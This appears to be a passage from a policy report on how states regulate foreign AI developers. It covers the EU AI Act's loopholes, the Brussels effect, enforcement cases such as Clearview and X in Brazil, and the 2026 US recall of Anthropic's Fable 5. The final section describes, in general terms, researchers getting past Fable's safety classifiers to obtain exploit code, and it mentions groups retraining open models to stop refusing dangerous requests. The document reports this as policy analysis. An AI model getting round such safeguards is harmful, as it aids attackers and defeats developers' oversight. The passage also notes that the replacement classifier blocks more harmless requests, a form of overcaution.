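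A developer can try to stay outside the Act by excluding the EU from its licence. It can try to claim an exemption by calling a model in daily use a research project, or by using a licence that looks open-source but restricts what people may do with the weights. The Act also exempts systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which might tempt a company that sells mainly to armies to describe all its products that way.

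The Act's lighter categories depend partly on how a company describes its own product. Whether an AI system is high-risk can depend on its intended purpose, which the provider states in its instructions and advertising. A provider could, for example, describe a tool for ranking job applicants as an aid to "organising" them. The July amendments confirm that a provider's stated purpose decides whether a system counts as a safety component. They may spare makers of harmless products some paperwork, but they also benefit providers who word their descriptions carefully.

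For models, the easiest threshold to stay under is the 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, since a company might stop just short of it. The gain would be limited, because the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Frontier developers would gain nothing, as their models are well above it.

Recital 22 addresses only the tactic of running a system abroad and sending the results back to the EU, and the word "intended" leaves a loophole even there. If the foreign firm that scores the Spanish bank's loan applications bought its software from a third company, that company can say it did not know the scores were going to Spain. The recital works best against companies that arranged to send the work abroad themselves, and their contracts would usually show this.

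### Access to restricted models

EU bodies did not get access to Anthropic's strongest model until months after its release. Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power over developers and relies on their cooperation, yet it had already tested Claude Mythos Preview on its simulated network attack in April 2026.

The Act could not have closed that gap quickly, because the Commission could not enforce a request for access before August. It can now demand access to test a model, but only to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk. A developer that gives a model only to a few selected partners outside Europe may not have placed it on the EU market, in which case the Commission has no clear right to see it.

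The Act also doesn't entitle anyone in Europe to use a model. A cyber-security agency that wants to use Heron to find weaknesses in hospital networks before criminals do needs the developer's agreement, and perhaps that of the developer's government. The Commission can threaten to remove a company's other products from the EU market only if the company has broken the rules, and declining to share a model with European defenders doesn't break any.

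## Do developers change a model for everyone or for one market only?

A developer that decides to follow the EU's AI Act must also choose whether to follow it everywhere. If it sells one model built to European rules worldwide, people in Kenya get the same protection as people in Spain, though Kenya has passed no such law. If it makes a separate European version, the rules apply only to the model sold in the EU.

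The first pattern got its name from *The Brussels Effect* (2012) by Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. She built on the older "California effect", in which companies that met California's strict rules to sell there often applied them to everything they made. The Brussels effect is de facto when companies extend EU rules to other countries for their own reasons, and de jure when other governments copy the rules into law.

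If a market state could count on developers to change a model for everyone, its conditions for accepting the imaginary model Heron would also apply to the version that attackers abroad use. That would partly address cross-border harm, which refusing the model does little to prevent.

### Bradford's five conditions

For its rules to become global standards, a jurisdiction needs a consumer market too large for companies to ignore, regulators with the skill and resources to enforce them, and the political will to write strict ones, as Bradford explains in *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021). The rules must also target something that can't easily leave, such as consumers rather than investors' money. The last condition is non-divisibility, meaning that making a separate version for one market is impossible or costs more than applying one standard everywhere.

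The EU does fairly well on the first four. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) puts its share of the world AI market at 15 per cent or more, although the paper predates ChatGPT and had to rely on rough proxies such as GDP. The Act is stricter than American federal law and applies wherever the developer is based, so moving a training run to Texas doesn't avoid it.

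China also has a huge market and strict rules for chatbots. But Siegmann and Anderljung expected little de facto "Beijing effect", because companies often already make a separate product for China. So for AI, most of the argument is about the fifth condition.

Bradford describes three kinds of non-divisibility. The legal kind arises when a company can't obey a ruling in one market without obeying it everywhere. Two companies can't merge in Europe and stay separate in America, so one major regulator can hold up a merger everywhere. In 2023 Britain blocked Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard, and Microsoft changed the deal before completing it.

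Technical non-divisibility means that a company can't separate its product or service by market. Bradford's example is data privacy, where companies that build privacy into a product tend to design it once, to the strictest standard. Economic non-divisibility means that the company could make two versions but would lose too much by giving up economies of scale.

Reputation can have a similar effect. Some companies could offer a separate version for Europe but don't, because they would be telling customers elsewhere that their interests matter less than Europeans'.

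If France refuses Heron, the developer can withhold the model there and still legally sell it in Canada. An AI regulator that refuses a model therefore lacks the power of a competition authority, which has something close to a worldwide veto when it blocks a merger.

### Where a model can be split

Siegmann and Anderljung use "forking" for the point at which a developer starts to make two versions. The earlier a developer forks, the more work it has to do twice. Using different training data for Europe requires a second training run, while showing a warning to European users takes a few lines of code.

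| Stage | What developers can do | Cost of a separate version |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing data and training | Normally once for the world | Very high |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Once for each set of weights | High, if the weights differ |
| Protecting the weights from theft | Once, since every market uses the same file | High |
| Further training on how to behave | Usually once, but could differ | Moderate |
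| Filters, warnings and age checks | Can differ by country | Low |
| Features such as image editing | Can differ by country | Low |
| Access | Can differ by country | Low |

Many of the Act's duties for the most capable models fall in the upper rows. If the EU's pressure led Heron's developer to secure its weights better, the weights used to serve customers in Japan would be safer too. The results of a test for help with biological weapons apply to Heron in Brazil as much as in Belgium, and if the developer then trains that ability out of the model, it is removed for users in every country.

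The bottom row shows withdrawal, the strongest measure the European Commission can request, which the developer can comply with by blocking Europe. Most hackers are elsewhere, so a European regulator worried about them would gain more from one worldwide change to Heron's training than from a complete withdrawal in the EU. But the regulator has less power to insist on that change, because the developer can always choose to leave instead.

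Developers can meet the requirements in the lower rows cheaply. Siegmann and Anderljung give the example of Tesla, which reduced its Autopilot driver assistance in Europe through a software update to meet new rules there and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A developer can also show users with European internet addresses a notice that they are talking to a machine.

OpenAI's changes after Italy's order in 2023, such as the objection form and the age check, didn't require a new model. If the Italian regulator had insisted that OpenAI remove Italians' data from the weights, the company would probably have had to retrain the model, which would have given it a reason to use the new one everywhere.

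A regulator's own rules can also limit its influence abroad. The draft Act that Siegmann and Anderljung studied required the data behind high-risk systems, such as tools for ranking job applicants, to suit the place where people would use them. They pointed out that if this meant training only on European data, developers would have to make a separate system for Europe, and few would want to sell it in Asia.

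A developer can limit a model to some users only if it can tell users apart. Siegmann and Anderljung expected this to be cheap, because a good-faith effort, such as checking internet addresses, would probably meet a company's duty. Nationality is harder to check than location. In an extreme case of non-divisibility, Anthropic switched off two models for everyone after an American order in June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using them.

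### The choice in numbers

Let m be the yearly profit that a developer makes in the market with the new rule. Let c be the yearly cost of applying the rule worldwide, including any customers it loses elsewhere, and s the yearly cost of a separate version for that market. The developer earns

one standard for everyone: m − c

a separate version: m − s

leaving the market: 0

and picks the highest. Siegmann and Anderljung's version of this comparison is more detailed, but the logic is the same.

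Heron's developer earns $2.4 billion a year from the EU after paying for computing, and $9.6 billion from the rest of the world. Suppose the developer knows before training begins that the EU requires it to leave certain copyrighted books out of the training data. Replacing the books with licensed material would cost $150 million a year, while training and maintaining a second Heron for Europe would cost $900 million, so the developer is clearly better off with one standard for everyone.

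Now suppose the EU bars the model from editing photographs of real people. Switching the feature off costs $20 million. Switching it off worldwide would also lose 5 per cent of the profit from outside Europe, or $480 million, so c is $500 million. Switching it off only in Europe would require another $10 million for location checks, so s is $30 million. Because s is less than c, the developer switches the feature off only in Europe.

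Finally, Country B, which brings in $360 million a year after computing costs, demands a Heron trained without any data about its residents. Heron is already trained, so the developer would need a new training run whether it made a separate version for Country B or replaced Heron for everyone. A separate version would cost $900 million. Replacing Heron for everyone would cost $1 billion, because some customers elsewhere would find the new model worse. The developer leaves Country B instead of doing either.

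| Rule (all figures in $ million a year) | m | c | s | One standard | Separate version | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: leave certain books out of training | 2,400 | 150 | 900 | 2,250 | 1,500 | One standard |
| EU: no editing of photos of real people | 2,400 | 500 | 30 | 1,900 | 2,370 | Separate version |
| B: retrain without residents' data | 360 | 1,000 | 900 | −640 | −540 | Leave |

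If the EU had made B's demand, the developer would have stayed and trained a European model, since $2.4 billion less $900 million leaves $1.5 billion. If B had announced its rule before Heron's training began, removing the data might have cost only $100 million, and the developer would probably have removed it for everyone. So small countries may have more influence over a model before training than after it, provided they can state their requirements early enough.

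The size of the market determines whether the developer stays, but not whether it adopts one standard or two, because m appears in both m − c and m − s. That choice depends partly on how much business the developer has elsewhere. If a separate Heron costs $900 million, applying the rule worldwide is better only if it costs less than about 9 per cent of the $9.6 billion earned outside Europe. A developer with the same total profit but two-thirds of it from the EU would earn only $4 billion outside, and would accept a worldwide rule costing up to 22 per cent of that. This is why Siegmann and Anderljung treat the EU's relative and absolute size as separate factors.

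The three options leave out waiting, which companies often do when they don't know c and s. Waiting also costs money. If Heron arrived in Europe 71 days late, its developer would forgo up to $470 million.

### What 375 releases show

GovAI studied 375 releases by four large developers since June 2018 and found that, compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of them in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK. Europeans waited 71 days, for example, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

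Claude 3 Opus was the only top-ranked model that Europeans had to wait for, going by Epoch AI's index of general ability. It held the top rank for part of the delay, and European businesses could use it through the API from the first day. British users never had to wait for a top-ranked model.

The researchers counted 68 delays and non-releases. This total seems to count each market separately, since 11 per cent of 375 is about 41 and 7 per cent is about 26. They tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation, chiefly data protection law, and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, poor support for a language, or a product that wasn't ready. The remaining three fall into neither group.

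The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused delays, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the period studied.

Delays became rarer over time. The researchers suggest that the companies became more commercial, with proper compliance departments and more reason to sell everywhere, and that regulators explained more clearly how data protection law applies to language models. Both explanations fit the choice model. Clearer rules, for example, make it cheaper to comply.

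In the first five months of 2026, the four companies didn't delay or withhold any public release in the EU or the UK. They did limit some models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, to selected organisations. GovAI suggests that American concerns about national security may now do more than European regulation to keep frontier models from Europeans. That is a large claim to base on a few months, but it matters because European legislators can't remove a barrier that comes from American security concerns.

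The figures in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) show when models became available. They don't support the article's report that European data rules are "stalling AI adoption", because a ten-week wait for one chatbot is little evidence of how many Europeans use AI.

The study also doesn't measure how strong the Brussels effect is. It records models that reached the EU late, but not models that developers changed worldwide to comply with EU rules. Developers could have made such changes to many of the 89 per cent of releases that reached the EU on time, or to none.

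### What companies say about their motives

Public sources are good evidence of when a model became available in each country, but weaker evidence of why. In July 2024 Meta said it would keep a multimodal Llama model out of the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model*. Meta was also lobbying against European rules, and such a statement puts pressure on legislators whether or not it gives the main reason for the decision.

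Companies also blame different laws. Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, noted that Apple cited the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, while OpenAI cited the AI Act and Meta cited data protection law. Each explanation could be true, because the products differed. But an outsider can't see the companies' internal estimates of c and s, or tell whether a company would have launched on time without the law. A company that cites regulation may have found a real legal obstacle, or may not have finished the compliance work for a market it considered less urgent.

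Comparisons are better evidence than statements. Britain kept the EU's data protection law after Brexit, so the two markets have had broadly similar data protection rules, yet the EU had more delays. GovAI thinks the likely reasons are more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the law applies to AI. Images, audio and video also met greater barriers, which fits an explanation based on personal data, because faces and voices identify people. Neither comparison is conclusive, since a company might also release in Britain first because it needs to support only one language there.

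Markeviciute reports that GovAI's John Lidiard, who worked on the study, wants legislators to count delay as a drawback when they write AI rules. That seems right, though a delay can also be useful, as the US delay in approving thalidomide was.

### Grok's two sets of limits

In early 2026, a dispute over Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, led to a clear example of a product that differs between markets. Users had been asking Grok to edit photographs of people, including children, to make them appear undressed, and it often did. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia did so the next day, and the Philippines soon followed. Britain's media regulator and California's attorney general opened investigations.

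X first restricted image generation on the network to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that Grok's account on X would stop editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, a limit that applied to all users worldwide. X would also stop people from generating images of real people in underwear or swimwear, but only where such images were illegal.

The second limit is a late fork, like those in the lower rows of the table. It costs little and lets X keep the feature wherever it is legal. But it protects people poorly, because it depends on the law where the user is, and the person in the picture may live elsewhere. The worldwide limit on editing photographs therefore mattered more to victims.

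X hasn't publicly explained why it made one limit worldwide and the other local. The worldwide limit covered the behaviour that had caused the most outrage, which fits Bradford's point about reputation. Several governments were also acting at once, so the change can't be credited to any one of them.

The three Asian countries restored access within about three weeks, after X promised better safeguards. Journalists could still get sexualised pictures from Grok after the announcement, so X's two limits may have differed less in practice than on paper. Like South Korea's action against DeepSeek, the blocks pushed the company to change its product. X had less to lose by changing a feature than by losing three large markets.

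### Forecasts of the Act's influence

Siegmann and Anderljung predicted in 2022 that parts of the Act would spread beyond the EU. They thought this most likely for products with one worldwide design, such as medical devices, where a company that changed the design for one market might have to repeat expensive clinical studies. They thought it unlikely for credit scoring and government systems, which companies usually build for one country. For foundation models, the general-purpose models underneath many products, they expected some spread if compliance meant changing how the models were trained.

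There was good reason to expect EU rules to spread to other markets. One study found that 58 per cent of popular websites gave American users the rights to delete their data and to take it elsewhere, both of which come from the EU's data protection law. But a website can offer everyone a delete button at little cost, and rules that make a model worse at something customers want won't spread as easily.

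Their warning that companies might launch in other markets first has proved partly right, though data protection law seems to have been the main cause. Whether the Act has changed frontier models worldwide is much harder to judge. The large American developers send the Commission safety frameworks and model reports, but they were already publishing similar documents in 2023, before the Act became law. The policy analyst Engler, whom Siegmann and Anderljung cite, expected the Act to have a global impact but only a limited Brussels effect, and nothing in the release data contradicts that.

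*The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) accepts that the Act will probably spread, but warns that countries copying it would also copy its weaknesses. The Act borrows its method from product safety law, which treats risk as the likelihood of an event multiplied by its severity. This works for a machine that might crush a hand, but is much less suited to discrimination, or to many small intrusions on privacy that become serious only together. The Act also leaves companies and private standards bodies to turn its general requirements into technical ones. Once other countries have copied these weaknesses, the EU may find it harder to fix them by treaty.

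The same worry applies to a national veto. A government that copied the Act's rules for general-purpose models would still have no power to refuse a frontier model before release. It would also lack the EU's large market, which is much of the reason developers answer the Commission's letters. Siegmann and Anderljung note that more than a dozen countries copied the EU's 1985 law on liability for faulty products, although that law had led to little litigation in the EU itself.

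### Has the Brussels effect faded?

Critics of EU regulation still write as though the effect is strong. ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally favours lighter regulation of technology, argues in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) that the EU imposes its rules on poorer countries through conditions on access to its market, without the consent of the people affected. The paper cites, among other evidence, a study of data privacy laws that governments outside Europe adopted partly to keep their access to the EU.

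*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) had already rejected the charge of "regulatory imperialism". It argued that the EU was mainly building its own single market, and that its influence abroad was a by-product. Foreign companies followed the rules reluctantly, to keep their European customers. Both accounts still describe people living under a rule they had no vote on. They differ over whether the EU is to blame, which matters little to a Kenyan firm paying to comply.

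The better evidence that the effect is fading comes from the EU itself. In July 2026 it amended the Act, delaying some duties for high-risk systems until December 2027. Markeviciute reports that the European Parliament is also considering easing data protection law for AI developers. A rule can't raise standards elsewhere unless it is stricter than the rules already there, and companies have little reason to build it into their products until it applies. Bradford predicted in 2014 that any limits to the EU's regulatory power would likely come from within the EU.

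The EU is also reviewing its copyright rules to protect authors, and Markeviciute warns that applying them too rigidly could make the most advanced models harder to get in Europe. Copyright rules affect training data, and training is the stage where separate versions cost most, so the rules could change models worldwide or lead developers to leave Europe out.

Lancieri and co-authors, who warned of a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation, see several possible outcomes of this contest between governments and companies. Companies may exploit gaps between national rules, or have to satisfy many conflicting ones. Groups of like-minded countries may agree on common rules, or governments may turn inward and protect their own industries.

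The choice model helps to show when each outcome is likely. If separate versions cost little to make, every country can have its own rules and its own version of Heron (fragmentation), and a developer can sell the least restricted version wherever the law is weakest (arbitrage). When a group of countries adopts one rule, it raises m, the profit a developer would lose by leaving, and the developer needs fewer versions. If rules are so strict or so contradictory that both c and s exceed m, foreign developers stay away and local ones take their place, as has largely happened in China.

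## What can a state do to a foreign developer that ignores its refusal?

A developer that values a market usually negotiates with its regulator or leaves. But it can also keep serving the country's residents while ignoring the regulator's letters and leaving its fines unpaid. The state can then block the service, but a block stops casual users better than determined ones. To do more, the state needs something within its reach that the developer can't do without.

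### What lies within reach

| Hold | Who has it | How fast it works | How a developer avoids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local subsidiary, bank accounts, property | States where the developer or a sister company does business | Days for a freeze, years for a disputed fine | Closing the office and keeping money elsewhere |
| Staff and executives | States where they live or travel | At once after an arrest, but cases take years | Moving staff and not travelling |
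| Lawsuits by victims | States whose courts accept the case | Years | Having nothing local to seize |
| Payments | States whose banks and card processors handle them | Weeks | Resellers, foreign accounts, cryptocurrency |
| Data centres | States where they stand | Days to months | Serving users from another country |
| Chips and chipmaking tools | A handful of states | Months to years | Stockpiling, other suppliers |

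An arrest puts more pressure on a company than most fines, but it requires a crime. In August 2024 French police arrested Pavel Durov, chief executive of the messaging app Telegram, over criminal activity on the app. The next month Telegram said it would give authorities suspects' phone numbers and IP addresses in response to valid legal requests. The EU's AI Act provides for fines, not prison, for developers of general-purpose models, so a prosecutor seeking an arrest would need another law.

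American courts generally won't collect another country's fines, but many US states' laws let them enforce a foreign judgment that awards damages to a victim. If a country makes developers liable to the people they injure, those people may therefore be able to collect damages in California even though the country's regulator could not collect a fine there. The American court would still ask whether the foreign court had good grounds for hearing the case.

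Since 2010, Norway has barred its banks from processing payments to gambling sites that lack a Norwegian licence, and some gamblers have responded by paying through foreign electronic wallets. A similar rule would cut a developer's income from subscriptions, but it wouldn't affect people who use a model for free.

### Clearview's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, a New York company, copies photographs of faces from the public internet, turns each face into a numerical code and sells searches of the collection, mainly to police forces. EU data protection law applies to companies outside the EU that monitor the behaviour of people inside it (Library of Congress, *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU's General Data Protection Regulation*, 2024).

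Greece, Italy and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. The French regulator gave it two months to prove that it had stopped collecting data on people in France without a legal basis. Clearview sent nothing, and the regulator added a €5.2 million penalty, according to EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023). The Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. These penalties total €95.7 million, about half the company's value by one estimate in January 2024.

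By April 2025 Clearview had not paid a single euro, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by Greek and Italian journalists. Greece's consulate in New York tried to serve the Greek decision, but nobody from Clearview came to pick up the papers. Greek officials couldn't collect the fine either, because the company had no business in Europe and no treaty obliges American authorities to help. One official told Solomon "We don't expect to get the payment" and said the purpose was to name and shame.

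Clearview signed for its summons to the French hearing but didn't attend, according to the French regulator, CNIL (2022). It called the Dutch decision "unenforceable" (DailyAI's *Clearview AI fined $33m for facial recognition image scraping* (2024)). It also never filed an objection to that decision, so it lost the right to appeal, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. The fine is final under Dutch law but has so far had no effect in New York.

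The regulators had some success. Clearview says it has no customers in the EU, and Solomon found that people there could apparently reach its tool only through a VPN. If the aim was to keep European police from using Clearview, the refusal largely held, although the company had never fully launched in Europe. The regulators also wanted Clearview to delete Europeans' photographs, but these are stored on computers the regulators can't reach. A regulator that ordered a foreign developer to remove residents' data from a model's weights would face the same difficulty.

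The Dutch authority has since turned to people it can reach. Its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, warned that Dutch organisations using Clearview could expect heavy fines, and the authority began examining whether the company's directors were personally liable. In October 2025 the Austrian campaign group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, who could face prison if they travelled to Europe. Austria treats some data protection violations as crimes, but many countries don't. Executives who have no need to visit Europe can also accept that risk.

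### What the British courts decided

Britain is the only European country where Clearview went to court. The Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, fined it £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. A tribunal overturned both in 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies, whose work the tribunal considered outside the law's scope.

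The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025. According to its official summary, *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the exclusion for state activities doesn't cover a private company just because its customers are states. Automatically collecting and sorting data for somebody to use later can count as monitoring. A company can also come under the law when its work relates to its customers' monitoring. Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026) reports that the judges compared Clearview with a CCTV system, which monitors people as soon as it starts recording, even if nobody watches the footage.

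Clearview took the case to the Court of Appeal, which heard it in October 2026. The company denies that it monitors behaviour, that its work relates to its customers' monitoring, and that the law covers services to foreign states (Rijo (2026), *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). It also argued that an order to delete the data could end its business (Burt (2026), *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

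If the Upper Tribunal's reading survives, regulators could try applying it to AI developers who collect personal data from the web. That would be harder because a language model, unlike the database in this case, doesn't keep a searchable file on each person. A ruling on jurisdiction also establishes only that the regulator may issue a fine. The Upper Tribunal sent the case back for a hearing on whether the penalties were justified, and even after winning that, the Commissioner would still have to collect the money from a company in New York.

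### Brazil and X

In 2024 Alexandre de Moraes, a judge on Brazil's Supreme Court, ordered the social network X to block accounts in an investigation of false news and hate speech. X called the orders censorship. In mid-August it closed its Brazilian office without naming the legal representative that Brazilian law requires. Moraes gave it 24 hours to name one, then ordered its suspension on 30 August.

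Brazil could still collect fines from X after it closed its office there, because its owner, Elon Musk, had another business in the country. Moraes treated X and the satellite internet provider Starlink as a "de facto economic group" whose members were liable for each other's fines, and the companies failed to appeal in time, according to Correio Braziliense (2024). He froze the accounts of both on 29 August. On 11 September he ordered the transfer of R$18.35 million ($3.3 million) from those accounts to the treasury, including R$11.07 million from Starlink (Congresso em Foco). The banks confirmed the transfer the next day.

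Using Starlink's money to pay X's debts stretched ordinary company law. Musk owned only about 40 per cent of SpaceX, Starlink's parent, so some of that money belonged to other investors (Digital Watch's *Brazil unfreezes Starlink and X accounts after fine payment*). Starlink at first told the telecoms regulator that it wouldn't block X for its own internet customers, then gave in while its assets were still frozen (ABC News' *Musk's Starlink backtracks and will comply with judge's order to block X*).

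The dispute continued after the money was collected, because X still hadn't named a representative or blocked the accounts. An update to its app then let Brazilians use it again. The court responded by fining X R$5 million a day and setting a fine of R$50,000 a day (about $9,000) for any person or organisation that used a VPN or similar means to get round the suspension, according to JURIST's *X must pay fines to resume activities in Brazil* (2024).

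By late September X had appointed a lawyer as its representative and started blocking the accounts. It paid about $5.2 million in fines (Global Voices' *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down* (2024)). Moraes let X return on 8 October, 39 days after he ordered the suspension.

Brazil was X's sixth-biggest market, with about 21.5 million users, and many of them had moved to Bluesky and Threads during the suspension, according to CNN (2024). That probably hurt X more than the fines did. The case also moved quickly because, unusually, one judge could issue the orders, fine the company and seize the money himself. A panel of the court backed the suspension unanimously, but in most democracies a regulator would have to persuade an independent court before it froze any assets, and few courts would let it collect one company's fine from another company that the same person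 partly owned.

### Three developers that defy a refusal

Suppose the EU has asked Heron's developer to withdraw the model, and the developer refuses.

If the developer is an American company with two thousand staff in Dublin and Paris, the Commission can collect a fine from it. The largest fine would be $600 million. European customers pay the company $4 billion a year, or about $333 million a month, so a court could cover the fine in under two months by diverting those payments, without seizing the offices.

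The company would appeal, and that can take years. The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018 over its Android phone software. A lower court cut the fine to about €4.1 billion in 2022, and the EU's top court upheld the reduced fine in July 2026, according to Law360's *EU Top Court Upholds €4.1B Google Android Fine*. But Google changed its European licensing terms about three months after the original decision. A company that wants to stay in Europe has good reason to change its conduct early, even while it appeals the fine.

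A Chinese laboratory with no office in Europe is much closer to Clearview's position, and the Commission would have little means of collecting a fine from it. The Commission could do more by copying the Dutch and acting against European companies that use the model, since a bank in Milan could lose its licence. This would work better against a laboratory that sells to businesses than it did against Clearview, which claimed to have no European customers, but it would not stop fraudsters from using Heron.

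Some Chinese developers belong to larger groups, though. ByteDance makes the Doubao chatbot and owns TikTok, which has a large business in Europe. Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million in 2025, and by June 2026 it was reconsidering its accompanying ban on data transfers after a court ruling (The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026)). A European court might be less willing to make TikTok pay for Doubao than Moraes was to make Starlink pay for X, but ByteDance would still have to consider the possibility, unlike DeepSeek, which has no such sister company.

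If an anonymous group publishes a model's weights, the regulator has nobody to fine. Solomon's journalists found face-search services that already work this way, with hidden operators, offshore servers and payment in cryptocurrency. The group probably couldn't train Heron itself, because a frontier training run needs thousands of chips and the supplier will know the customer. It is more likely to publish a stolen copy, or an open model that it has retrained, with far less computing, to stop refusing dangerous requests. The state can prosecute residents who use the model for crimes. The police would have to find the publishers, and the copies will have spread by the time they do.

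### What the refusing state could lose

The developer has leverage too. In the previous section's example, leaving Country B costs Heron's developer $360 million a year. If B's hospitals, banks and ministries have built their software around Heron and would have to spend $1.5 billion to replace it, B loses about four times as much in the first year. The developer can offer to leave and wait for those customers to complain to the minister.

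B's position depends on how good the alternatives are. Brazilians replaced X in days because Bluesky and Threads offered much the same service. If another model could take over Heron's work for $100 million, B could accept losing the developer. A government that expects to regulate AI firmly should therefore have its ministries buy from more than one supplier, or keep an open-weight model ready, before a dispute begins.

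Cloud services are harder to replace than chatbots. American companies hold around 70 per cent of Europe's cloud market, and some of them, such as Google, also develop frontier models. A ministry that wants to act against Google's model might store its files on Google's servers. Google would be reckless to threaten those files, since every other government would notice, but officials may go easier on the company even without a threat.

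The Recursive reported that Austria urged the EU to try to attract Anthropic after an American order in June 2026 cut Europeans off from two of the company's models. A government that is trying to attract a developer will be slower to fine it.

The developer's own government may also retaliate. In July 2026 the United States announced tariffs of 25 per cent on some Brazilian goods, aimed at Brazil's policies on digital trade, intellectual property and the environment (Xinhua's *U.S. unveils 25 pct tariffs on certain goods from Brazil* (2026)). The US Supreme Court had struck down an earlier 50 per cent tariff in February, ruling that the president couldn't impose it under emergency powers. The new tariffs came almost two years after Brazil suspended X and covered several grievances, so they can't be attributed to that case alone. But they are a heavier penalty than X could have imposed on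 Brazil by itself, and they fall on exporters who had no part in the dispute. The United States exempted coffee and beef, which matter to American shoppers.

### Large markets and scarce inputs

A threat to leave works only if the developer is willing to carry it out. Google stayed in Europe throughout its eight-year fight against its fine. If Heron's developer left the EU, it would give up $2.4 billion a year after computing costs, and a rival would take over its customers. Few companies could justify that to their shareholders. If a foreign government uses economic coercion against the EU, a law in force since the end of 2023 also lets the EU respond with restrictions on trade and services.

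A few states control things that every frontier developer needs. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government licenses their export. Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korea makes most of the fast memory they use. Writing about American power over Europe, The Recursive points out that a government needs to control only one critical link to influence the whole supply chain, and the same reasoning applies to the Netherlands.

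This kind of leverage suits a dispute between governments better than a dispute with one developer. ASML sells to chipmakers, not to AI companies, so withholding its machines to punish Heron's developer would also hurt carmakers, phone companies and ASML itself, the largest Dutch firm. The effect would take months or years to appear, because installed machines and chips would keep working. ASML also relies on American parts, which gives Washington a say in its exports. The threat is more useful for discouraging retaliation. If the United States put tariffs on Dutch goods over a fine, the Netherlands would have something to bargain with that Brazil lacked.

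A state with a small market and no scarce inputs has neither advantage. Brazil brought X back in 39 days because X wanted its 21.5 million users there. A country of three million people that took the same steps as Moraes might have lost the service.

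## Can the developer's home state stop a model everywhere?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, and within hours the company had switched off its two newest models for every user in the world. Brazil, by contrast, needed 39 days and money from a second company to make X comply. The US needed no help from banks, app stores or other governments because Anthropic was an American company and had kept its weights private. The department's legal authority was much less certain than its practical power.

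### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but smaller AI systems called classifiers checked each conversation and blocked requests that looked like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive security work.

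Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government heard about their report, and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said officials then asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that the company refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

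The letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The letter didn't explain the security concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

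Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality as they logged in, so it cut off everyone, although the department had not told it to cut off Americans. Its older models kept running.

On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a second letter allowing certain trusted partners, including their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again. The first organisations to regain access were American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable remained unavailable until the department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day.

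By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its strongest models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for their research. No statute entitled officials to any of this. They got it by keeping a popular product off the market, much as Italy's Garante did with ChatGPT.

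### How dangerous was the bypass?

Sacks said the bypass gave users a working cyber weapon and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The flaws Fable found were minor, and the company said they were already known.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. Every model it tested, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one piece of exploit code.

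Anthropic was testing its own defence, but it named the models, and anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the tests. The tests show that Fable did nothing special with the flaws Amazon happened to try, but not how far the same trick would have got against a well-defended target, where the underlying model is much better than its rivals. Anthropic says the technique unlocked none of that extra ability. It also says that researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which recalled the model, so the department's own experts had apparently told it that the safeguards were good, though perhaps only after the recall.

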